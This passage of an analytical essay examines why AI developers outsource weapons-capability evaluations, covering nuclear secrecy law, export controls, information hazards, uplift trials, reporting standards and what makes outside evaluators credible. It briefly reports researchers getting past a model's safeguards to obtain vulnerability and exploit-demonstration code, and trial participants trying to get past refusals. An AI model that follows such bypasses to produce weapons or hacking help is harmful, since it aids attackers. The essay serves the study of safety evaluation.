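The NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified information, and Anthropic did not want to show the NNSA its users' conversations. The synthetic prompts let them discuss concrete cases without revealing either.

The list of indicators the NNSA gave Anthropic for spotting dangerous conversations is the clearest example of how the law shapes the division of work. A virologist who writes a rubric for a developer can explain why each point is there, but the NNSA kept at least some of its reasons to itself. Anthropic can now run the classifier on its own but can't judge whether the list covers everything that matters.

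Other developers could in principle have the same arrangement. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), but they would still need the NNSA's time. Zhang and Henderson worry that private conversations with the government may work for a few large companies and leave smaller ones with no clear procedure when their models reach the same level of capability.

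### What the classifier's scores imply

In the synthetic test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the other 5.2% of harmful prompts passed as benign.

These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. The only errors were the missed harmful prompts, so if h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

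0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

and h is about 0.73. FedScoop gives the total as more than 300. With 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of innocent nuclear conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05).

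A false-positive rate of 3.7% would matter in real use, because most people who ask about nuclear subjects have innocent reasons. Suppose 100,000 people ask about reactors, radiotherapy or arms treaties, and another 100 want help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100, but it would also flag 3,700 innocent conversations, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct. At a rate of 0.1%, it would flag 100 innocent conversations, and about half the flags would be correct. The synthetic test can't distinguish between these two rates. Anthropic took the clean result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 80 prompts are too few to support that conclusion.

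When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. Anthropic also says the classifier caught prompts from the company's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red teamers were not writing prompts to test the classifier, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they tried or how many the classifier missed.

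The 94.8% score is also limited because the NNSA supplied both the indicators behind the classifier and the examples behind the test prompts. A high score shows that Anthropic reproduced the agency's judgement well. It is weaker evidence that the classifier would detect a weapons programme whose questions don't resemble the agency's examples.

### Whether a model has secrets to leak

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls Anthropic's promise of protection security theatre. She argues that a language model is limited by its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier serves no purpose.

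The objection is wrong if it means that a model trained on public text cannot, in principle, produce a secret. Morland's article in the *Progressive* case alarmed the government although he had built it from public material, and so did Phillips's student design. Under the born secret doctrine, a model could likewise produce Restricted Data without having seen any.

It is stronger as a claim about what models actually do. Morland interviewed experts, pursued their hints and checked his ideas against each other. A model that fluently summarizes the open literature has not done this, and nuclear weapons also require material and industrial plant that no text can supply. The NNSA may know whether Claude ever came close to a real secret, but neither it nor Anthropic has published an answer. The law that leaves the testing to the agency also prevents outsiders like Khlaaf from checking the result.

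A classifier could still be useful even if she is right about Claude's knowledge. It flags conversations that suggest someone is trying to develop a weapon, and a company would want to notice such a person even if the model had only public information to offer. That would be a reason to monitor users, but it would not show that the model gives uplift.

### Biology and chemistry

American law has no biological or chemical equivalent of Restricted Data. Governments classify some information in these fields, for example on foreign weapons programmes, but an official has to decide to classify it. A company that works out a dangerous laboratory method from published papers can lawfully write it down, put it in a rubric and use it to grade a model.

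The weapons statutes mainly regulate physical items and what they are for. The federal ban on biological weapons makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. It exempts protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes. The chemical weapons statute, which puts the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law, also exempts peaceful and protective purposes, provided that the type and quantity of the chemical are consistent with them. It also forbids people to "assist or induce, in any way" a violation, which is broad enough to cover advice, but an employee who asks a helpful-only model for a synthesis route and grades the answer is not assisting anyone.

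One federal law forbids teaching or distributing instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that they be used in a federal crime of violence. It also forbids teaching a particular person while knowing that this person intends such a crime. Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, it has no lower "reason to believe" standard, so careful testers face little risk under it.

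British law is stricter than American law about possession. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it can be an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Academic research can count as an excuse, and safety testing presumably would too, but a small British contractor holding weapons instructions still faces more legal risk than an American one. The same would be true of a developer's own staff in London, so the law gives the developer no particular reason to prefer a contractor, although a government tester would face the least risk.

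Laboratory work can fall under the American select-agent rules, which list dangerous pathogens and toxins, along with some genetic material from which infectious viruses can be made. Anyone who wants to hold them must register with the government, secure the premises and have staff pass an FBI security risk assessment. An AI company that wanted to learn whether novices with a chatbot could grow a listed pathogen would need a registered laboratory, and would do better to work with an existing one. In practice, a responsible organiser would use a harmless organism, which the rules do not cover. The rules also do not apply to text-based tests, such as the acquisition trial that Anthropic ran in 2025.

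Developers use outside experts heavily in both biology and nuclear matters, even though the law restricts biology much less, so legal limits are not the main reason for outsourcing. No secrecy law stopped Anthropic's own staff from doing the grading it gave to Deloitte or writing the chemical tests it left to government institutes. The law does explain why Anthropic can hold the rubrics and read the answers in biology but receives only metrics and a list of indicators in the nuclear field.

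In biology and chemistry, a developer has to go to the government because of secrecy only when a test draws on classified intelligence about hostile states. Most tests of whether a model helps amateurs don't use such intelligence.

### Hacking

Under computer-misuse law, the legality of an attack depends on permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to damage one by sending it a harmful program. The British Computer Misuse Act 1990 is also built around unauthorized access. A developer can authorize its model to attack a simulated network that the developer owns, and a contractor that runs a cyber range can likewise authorize attacks on it.

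Developers and contractors both need consent from whoever controls a real system before they test it. An experienced security firm may be more skilled at drafting the agreement and keeping within it. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, and the policy covers company employees and outside researchers alike.

British law also makes it an offence to supply a hacking tool believing that it is likely to be used in a computer crime. A firm that sells exploits to a developer for testing can cite the developer's lawful purpose. Here too, the risk comes mainly from careless distribution, and outsourcing the work does not remove it.

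American developers already do much of their hacking testing in-house, so computer-misuse law explains almost none of the outsourcing in this field.

### Export controls and foreign staff

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. A company may therefore need a licence before it shows a document to one of its own engineers or discusses it with them, depending on the engineer's nationality and what the document contains.

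Export controls cover some of the knowledge used to test AI models for weapons capabilities, including technology for developing or producing certain pathogens, toxins and chemicals. Since 2022 they have also covered some tools and know-how for software that breaks into computers, though these rules allow people to report and fix vulnerabilities. Published information is exempt, so a benchmark question based on a journal article is not controlled, but unpublished production know-how from a biodefence laboratory may be.

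AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the rules on sharing controlled information with foreign staff give them a modest reason to leave that information with a contractor and receive only the test scores. The contractor has to follow the same rules, but a biodefence firm is more likely than an AI company to have a compliance office and a workforce of American citizens.

Whether export controls cover the model's answers is a harder question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. On that theory, a foreign employee who read a helpful-only model's unpublished method for producing a listed toxin would be receiving an export. The theory is untested, but it would make even internal red teaming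 a legal risk and give the developer a reason to use only American citizens as testers, whether inside or outside the company.

### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, export controls directly interfered with outsourcing. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

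The Commerce Department responded on 12 June with a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Since Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone. It later reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

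The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a statutory power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground hardly explains a ban on all foreigners. Commerce had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

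Harvard Law Review explains that access to a model looks more like a cloud service than a transfer of technology, because the user sends questions and gets answers but never sees the weights or the source code. The regulations do not treat handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct its source code. This weakens an argument Commerce could make, that a user who asks enough questions can train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

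The directive's wording covered foreign evaluators and made no exception for allied governments or for testing. The UK AI Security Institute had helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. British officials asked the White House for an exemption, but *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 15 June that they had achieved little. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists foreign AI safety institutes among the bodies affected by American limits on access. It also reports that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it.

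The institute therefore almost certainly could not lawfully use the two models for at least two weeks unless it obtained a licence, and no public record of one has appeared. Neither Anthropic nor the institute has said what happened to any access the institute still had on 12 June. American evaluators with foreign staff faced a similar problem. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a deemed export could occur whenever foreign employees, contractors or affiliates used a controlled model, even indirectly.

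The government first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when a second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations. According to Chatham House, all of them were American. The text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also exempts the listed organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

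Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that after the directive the company trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to important new models and help from its technical staff. It also told Commerce that it would work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

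So the directive made outsourcing to foreign evaluators harder and less certain, and made early testing by the American government more attractive as a way to avoid another order. An executive order of 2 June had already encouraged such testing by setting up a voluntary government preview of certain models before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a classified threshold determines which models the preview covers. Developers aren't allowed to see the threshold, so they need the government to tell them whether a model is covered. The EU, by contrast, has a published legal basis for evaluating models.

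Foreign evaluators have not fully regained their access since the controls ended. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a *Financial Times* report that similar American organisations did get access. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the same report, adds that some British officials suspected the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment.

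The June directive can't be the direct legal cause, because the government had withdrawn it two months earlier. OpenAI also let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same month, so there was no general ban on British testing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, although it had no access to Mythos 5.1. A developer that once had to withdraw a product overnight may prefer to ask Washington before giving its next model to a foreign government, even if no law requires it. That would fit Anthropic's behaviour, but so would an ordinary commercial or scheduling decision.

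### The law's effect in each field

| Field | What the law mainly restricts | What a developer can lawfully do itself | Effect on outsourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Information, under the Atomic Energy Act | Test with public information, and run a classifier built from shareable indicators | Requires it for any test that depends on the classified truth, though no law requires the test |
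| Biological weapons | Agents, toxins and harmful purposes; possession of listed pathogens | Write questions and rubrics, grade answers, and run trials on paper or with harmless organisms | Hardly matters for text-based tests; encourages it for work with listed pathogens |
| Chemical weapons | Chemicals held for harmful purposes, and help to people who want to make weapons | Write questions and grade answers | Hardly matters, except where a test draws on classified intelligence |
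| Hacking | Access to computers without permission | Attack its own systems and simulated networks, and other systems with the owner's consent | Hardly matters |
| Any field, where foreign nationals take part | Release of controlled technology and, for 18 days in June 2026, access to two models | Share published information freely; share controlled information under a licence where one is needed | Mildly encourages the use of American contractors; can block foreign evaluators |

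## Limiting how many people learn dangerous information

American law lets a developer write a detailed exam on biological weapons, but the developer may still want very few people to read it. Perhaps companies outsource this work because dangerous knowledge is safer with specialists who already have it. They would be guarding against an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

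Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to weapons tests. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general approach, which may be all that a skilled person needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing out facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options, and learning which ones worry experts shortens the search.

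### Why a weapons test is itself hazardous

A leaked weapons exam could help an attacker as well as spoil the exam, because its questions show which steps specialists consider important and its answers show how to carry them out. The marking scheme may reveal even more. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a human uplift trial that used one scale to measure whether participants had included every key step and another to measure whether they had included the tacit information those steps require. The marking scheme therefore had to contain both.

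Such a test can be hazardous even if everything in it comes from published papers, because its authors have already worked out which methods matter and which are dead ends. An attacker with only the papers would have to do that work themselves.

Testing a model on harmless organisms reveals much less dangerous information, but those who use the results have to assume that skill with a benign organism carries over to a dangerous one. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one such test, in which an outside firm, Sequitur Research, asked the model to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory.

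### The case for returning only scores

A biodefence consultancy already employs people who know about biological weapons. If it writes and runs the test and sends the developer only a score, the developer can find out whether its model has crossed a threshold without anyone new learning the answers. Anthropic came close to this position in 2023, when it wrote that sensitive results call for trusted third parties.

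The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold the test. Suppose each holder has a chance p of leaking it, on purpose or by accident, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n holders leaks it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who holds a piece of dangerous information has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten holders and 39% with 500. The 0.1% figure is invented, and vetting people would lower each holder's chance of leaking, but adding holders always raises the risk.

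The argument assumes that the specialists learn nothing dangerous from running the test, that the arrangement exposes nobody else to dangerous information, and that the developer needs only a score.

### OpenAI's study with Gryphon Scientific

OpenAI's 2024 trial is the best-documented example of a test designed around information hazards. OpenAI ran it with biosecurity specialists from Gryphon Scientific to test whether GPT-4 gave people better access to information about biological threats than the internet alone. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group was randomly assigned to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half used only the internet.

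Gryphon wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task dealt with a different agent and process, so a participant who completed all five could not combine the answers into instructions for any one weapon. A Gryphon expert marked the answers without knowing who had used the model, a second outside expert confirmed the marks, and an OpenAI model checked them again.

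Every participant was a US citizen or permanent resident, passed a criminal background check and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Gryphon trained them in handling sensitive information, and they worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Because the experts who had the model used a helpful-only version of GPT-4, the whole expert group worked at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones and a supervisor watched their screens. OpenAI allowed access to the model only during the experiment.

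OpenAI also limited the study to 100 participants, partly because of cost and time and partly to reduce how many people were exposed to information about biological threats. Each repetition of the study would expose a new group, and studies by other developers would expose still more people.

On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

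The security measures made this result harder to interpret. With 25 people in each group, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (2.5 × √(2/n), where n is the group size), using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. That is a large difference. Detecting one half that size with the same probability would take 100 people in each group, or 400 in all, and OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons raises the number further, so a more precise trial would have exposed many more people to dangerous information.

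OpenAI gave the helpful-only model only to vetted experts, so the students used the ordinary GPT-4. Some of them spent a lot of time trying to get past its refusals. The students may therefore have gained less because of the model they used as well as their lack of knowledge. OpenAI also switched off tools such as web browsing for security reasons, which could have made the model less useful to both groups.

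These results describe a model from 2023, and OpenAI's assessment of the risk has changed since. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected its next models to reach the "High" level for biology in its Preparedness Framework, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, the first model to receive that rating, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* calls the decision precautionary, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. OpenAI gave the same explanation for rating GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

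By late 2026, OpenAI had test scores that supported the rating. On 30 October it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations that runs on the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model passed the thresholds for High on three of four biological tests after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. OpenAI rated it High, one level below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, lists separate biological evaluations for the High and Critical levels.

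The Gryphon study supports returning only scores less strongly than its precautions suggest, because they protected the information from the public, and to some extent from the participants, but not from OpenAI. OpenAI's own model checked the marks, so the answers and marking criteria must have passed through the company's systems. OpenAI also got the specialists' test as well as the score, and it still uses a set of questions on biological risk that it developed with Gryphon. GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% of them right, or 85.0% with every refusal counted as correct, against a threshold of 80%.

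### Five studies or one

Suppose five developers each want to run a trial as large as OpenAI's. Each trial needs 50 participants with access to a model, 50 without, and ten people to write and mark the tasks. The number of people exposed to dangerous information depends on what the developers share.

| Arrangement | People who write and mark | Participants | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer writes its own tasks and runs its own trial | 50 | 500 | 550 |
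| All five hire the same specialists but run separate trials | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| The specialists run one trial with a single control group | 10 | 300 | 310 |
| The specialists run an automated test on all five models | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Hiring the same specialists reduces the number of people exposed to dangerous information only from 550 to 510. If each developer hired a different firm, outsourcing wouldn't reduce the number at all. A joint trial reduces it by another 200, because all five models can be compared with the same 50 people working without one. But the developers would have to coordinate their releases or compare new models with old control results.

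Replacing human participants with an automated test does the most to reduce the number of people who learn dangerous information. A developer could do that without outside help, but if five developers each wrote their own test, 50 people would be exposed instead of the ten needed to write one shared test. Limiting exposure is therefore a better reason to share tests than to outsource them.

The number of people involved is too simple a measure of the risk, because some learn or already know more than others. A participant in OpenAI's trial saw five unrelated pieces of information, while whoever wrote the marking scheme knew all the answers. Gryphon's specialists probably learned less from the study than the students did, but they could also have leaked the most. A developer's choice of firm may therefore matter more than how many participants it recruits.

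### Keeping tests out of training data

Another reason testers keep questions secret is that a model trained on the answers can score well from memory.

In OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which Turner also describes, a model estimates the probability that an experiment supports a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not shared publicly. This secrecy would make sense even if the results were not dangerous.

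To keep a test out of training data, a developer has to keep it off the web and away from the people who assemble the training set, but other employees can read it. Containing a hazard requires limiting how many people read the information, including the developer's own staff. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe as an internal evaluation, so the company holds the results itself, which fits the purpose of protecting training data from the test much better than that of containing a hazard.

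An unpublished test is poor evidence that its owner fears a leak of weapons knowledge. SecureBio's summary scores are also poor evidence of this fear, because they are meant to prevent tuning.

### More people with unrestricted models

Outsourcing can reduce the number of people who hold a test while increasing the number who can use a helpful-only model, which is a model without refusals. The model may well be more dangerous than a stolen test, whose contents are fixed, because it can answer follow-up questions, correct mistakes and adapt a method to the equipment at hand. If a developer gives such a model to five outside organizations with ten testers each, 50 more people have access to it.

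Safe access takes a lot of work. In 2024, besides using the secure site, OpenAI encrypted the connection and ran the model on firewalled servers in a restricted part of its network. Every outside body that tests a helpful-only model needs comparable protection, and the developer has to trust each one to maintain it.

If specialists test the model on the developer's servers, their questions and the model's answers pass through those servers. In the 2024 study, OpenAI saved participants' messages to the model for later analysis. If the specialists instead run the model on their own machines, the developer has to give them a copy of the model's most dangerous version. The NNSA's tests of Claude show that stricter arrangements are possible, at least for a government agency.

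Even the specialists who mark a model's answers may learn something new. The argument for returning only scores works best when they already know what a good answer contains. That was a fair assumption in 2024, but by 2026 models were outscoring specialists on several of their own tests. A helpful-only model might now suggest a method the marker had never considered, revealing it to the marker and to anyone with access to the saved conversation.

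### What system cards leave out

Secrecy also makes a test harder for others to check. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's World-Class Bio test from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reports that Astra had been allowed to search the web in the original run, while the models it was compared with had not. The correction is small, but a reader with only the published score could not have found the mistake.

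Epoch AI accepts that some secrecy about biological tests is legitimate but doubts that information hazards fully explain it, because developers also leave out harmless details. For example, Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores for its 2025 acquisition trial. Readers need that range to understand the thresholds, and it would not help an attacker.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria, refined with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover, for example, how many questions a test has, how the graders worked and how well humans did. They apply only to the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test.

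*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were partly met by at least one, and 7 were met by none. The total is 23 rather than 28 perhaps because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

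These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and each report scored lower for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for the long-form biorisk questions it developed with Gryphon. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

OpenAI's two results fit the idea that developers disclose less about more dangerous subjects, though two tests are very little evidence. Other omissions had nothing to do with danger. For example, Google DeepMind did not report human scores for the Virology Capabilities Test, although SecureBio had already published them.

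OpenAI's handling of the same test shows how much a harmless detail can matter. Its o3 report used an early version in which the model picked a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio later required models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier format had hidden. OpenAI disclosed which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but readers also needed an explanation of what the format could hide.

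None of the three reports included an example test question, fully described the elicitation (the prompts and tools used to bring out a model's full ability), or stated what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. An example question could be hazardous, and details of elicitation might help an attacker. But a developer can say what result would have worried it without revealing how to make a weapon.

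Keeping test questions private can make a high score hard to interpret. For example, readers could not tell whether Anthropic's 33 private bioweapons questions, which came from Deloitte, required the model to recall facts, plan a project or reason about a technical problem.

Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so most others were probably worse. They left out uplift trials and red teaming, and their impression is that reporting has improved over time. Poor reporting is also common outside weapons testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests of all kinds, applies it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models, and describes systematic gaps in what developers report. Most AI tests don't involve weapons, so information hazards can't be the main cause of those gaps. Haste and the lack of a common format are more likely causes.

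Bostrom's paper on information hazards gives little support to blanket secrecy. He argues that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because information often does more good than harm. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. A developer that wants to release a model benefits if nobody can criticise its test, whatever its reason for keeping the test secret.

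### Publishing methods without the dangerous parts

Developers could disclose much more without publishing instructions for making weapons. In 2024, OpenAI showed a conversation with its helpful-only model with the sensitive parts blacked out. McCaslin and colleagues recommend redacting example questions in the same way, by removing the pathogen's name and the technical details. Readers could still see what kind of work the test requires, and one published example would do little to contaminate training data.

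If even a redacted version would reveal too much, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in its own report. A few more people see the material, but the public no longer has to rely entirely on the developer's word.

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing a test with its correct answers hashed. A cryptographic hash turns text into a string of characters that is very hard to convert back. A tester hashes the model's answer and checks whether the two strings match, so nobody needs a readable answer key. But the questions remain visible and can draw attention to dangerous topics. Anyone can also hash a long list of guesses and look for a match, which is one of the attacks Bricman examines. Changing a single letter changes the hash, so the method suits short answers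 with one exact wording, and testers could not use it to grade a laboratory protocol against a rubric.

In Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), the industry body sorts information by who should see it:

- The public should see the research question, the general method, the participants' backgrounds, the main findings and the study's limitations. It should also see example tasks that are safe to publish.
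- Trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, can also see detailed methods and full descriptions of threats. The most severe threats should remain mostly private.
- Private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model should go only to those who need them for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security body.

These rules depend partly on the results, since a finding that exposes a weakness in a model may have to stay private until the developer fixes it. Many of the experts consulted wanted developers to publish details about elicitation, but there was not enough agreement to recommend it. Some argued that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to be able to check that claim.

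The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to see even the most sensitive material when they need it for a decision, so its members evidently don't think a test's contents must always be kept from their own safety staff. Information hazards are therefore a much better explanation for withholding weapons tests from the public than for asking outsiders to write or run them.

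## What an outside name adds to a safety claim

Developers keep the details of most weapons tests private, so the public has to take someone's word for the results. A developer's own word is weak evidence because the developer earns more if its model looks safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies "checking their own homework" have a chequered record in other industries. An outside specialist has less to gain from a clean result. But if the specialist needs the developer's permission to publish bad news, the public may not be able to tell whether there was any.

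### When an outsider's report is evidence

In the economics of signalling, which Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, an action is informative if it would be harder or riskier for someone with something to hide. A degree can signal ability because a weaker student would find it harder to earn. A developer's assurance that its model is safe is a poor signal because a developer with a dangerous model can write the same words almost as easily. Inviting outside testers is a better signal because it exposes a developer with a dangerous model to the risk of a damaging report, which a safe model would receive only if a tester made a mistake.

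An outside evaluator's name works in a similar way to a product certificate. Buyers who can't judge a product rely on someone who has inspected it, and the certifier has a reputation to protect, because nobody values a certificate that every product gets. But companies prefer to hire lenient certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to be less strict. Reputation is a weaker safeguard for tests of a model's weapons capabilities than for most products, because people soon notice when a certified kettle is faulty but may not learn for years, if ever, that a clean report on a model was wrong.

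A favourable report is therefore evidence only if the outsider could have found something unwelcome and published it. This gives four conditions:

- **Adequate access.** A tester who has too little time, or only a model that refuses dangerous questions, may miss a capability that is there.
- **Choice of method.** A developer that picks the tests can pick ones its model will pass.
- **Freedom to publish.** Otherwise the developer can remove the bad news.
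- **Pay that does not depend on the result.** Otherwise the tester has a reason not to look hard.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) contains a similar list. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the four requirements as expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. The independence requirement is stricter than the condition on pay because it also rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially.

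Evaluators have a standard of their own, AEF-1, which members of the AI Evaluator Forum wrote. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes it as a set of minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access to carry out the evaluation. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, arranges its own principles under the standard's headings, which cover access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's autonomy, transparent methods and sensitive information. So evaluators and at least one developer agree on most of what makes a report credible. But the standard binds only the evaluators who adopt it. If a developer refuses them proper access, they can turn down the job or disclose the problem.

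### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could give serious help with a biological weapon. An evaluator with good access would detect this capability 80% of the time, and would wrongly report it in 10% of harmless models. If the evaluator publishes whatever it finds, a dangerous model gets a favourable report 20% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous after a favourable report is

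(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3%

If the developer can strike unwelcome findings from the report, and does so half the time, half of the unfavourable reports appear as favourable ones. A dangerous model then gets a favourable report 60% of the time and a harmless one 95% of the time, so a reader who sees a favourable report should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 0.12 / 0.88, or about 13.6%. Other defects weaken the report in the same way.

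| Evaluator's situation | Favourable report if the model is dangerous | Favourable report if it is harmless | Chance of danger after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good access, publishes everything | 20% | 90% | 5.3% |
| Poor access, detects only 30% of dangerous models, publishes everything | 70% | 90% | 16.3% |
| Good access, developer removes bad findings half the time | 60% | 95% | 13.6% |
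| Three independent evaluators, developer releases only a favourable report | 49% | 99.9% | 10.9% |
| Developer always removes bad findings | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that poor access can do as much damage as censorship. It also shows that some forms of control matter less than others. If the developer hires only one evaluator and can block the whole report but not edit it, a favourable report that is published is as strong evidence as one from an evaluator free to publish anything. Readers miss only the unfavourable reports. A reader who knew that the test had taken place could infer a bad result from the lack of a report, and would put the chance of danger at about 67% (0.16 / 0.24). But few readers know about a test that nobody reported, so a developer that wants people to believe its favourable reports should announce who is testing a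 model before the results come in.

### Access and time

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks to work. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation company, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

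Conditions had not clearly improved by the following summer. In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting much less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

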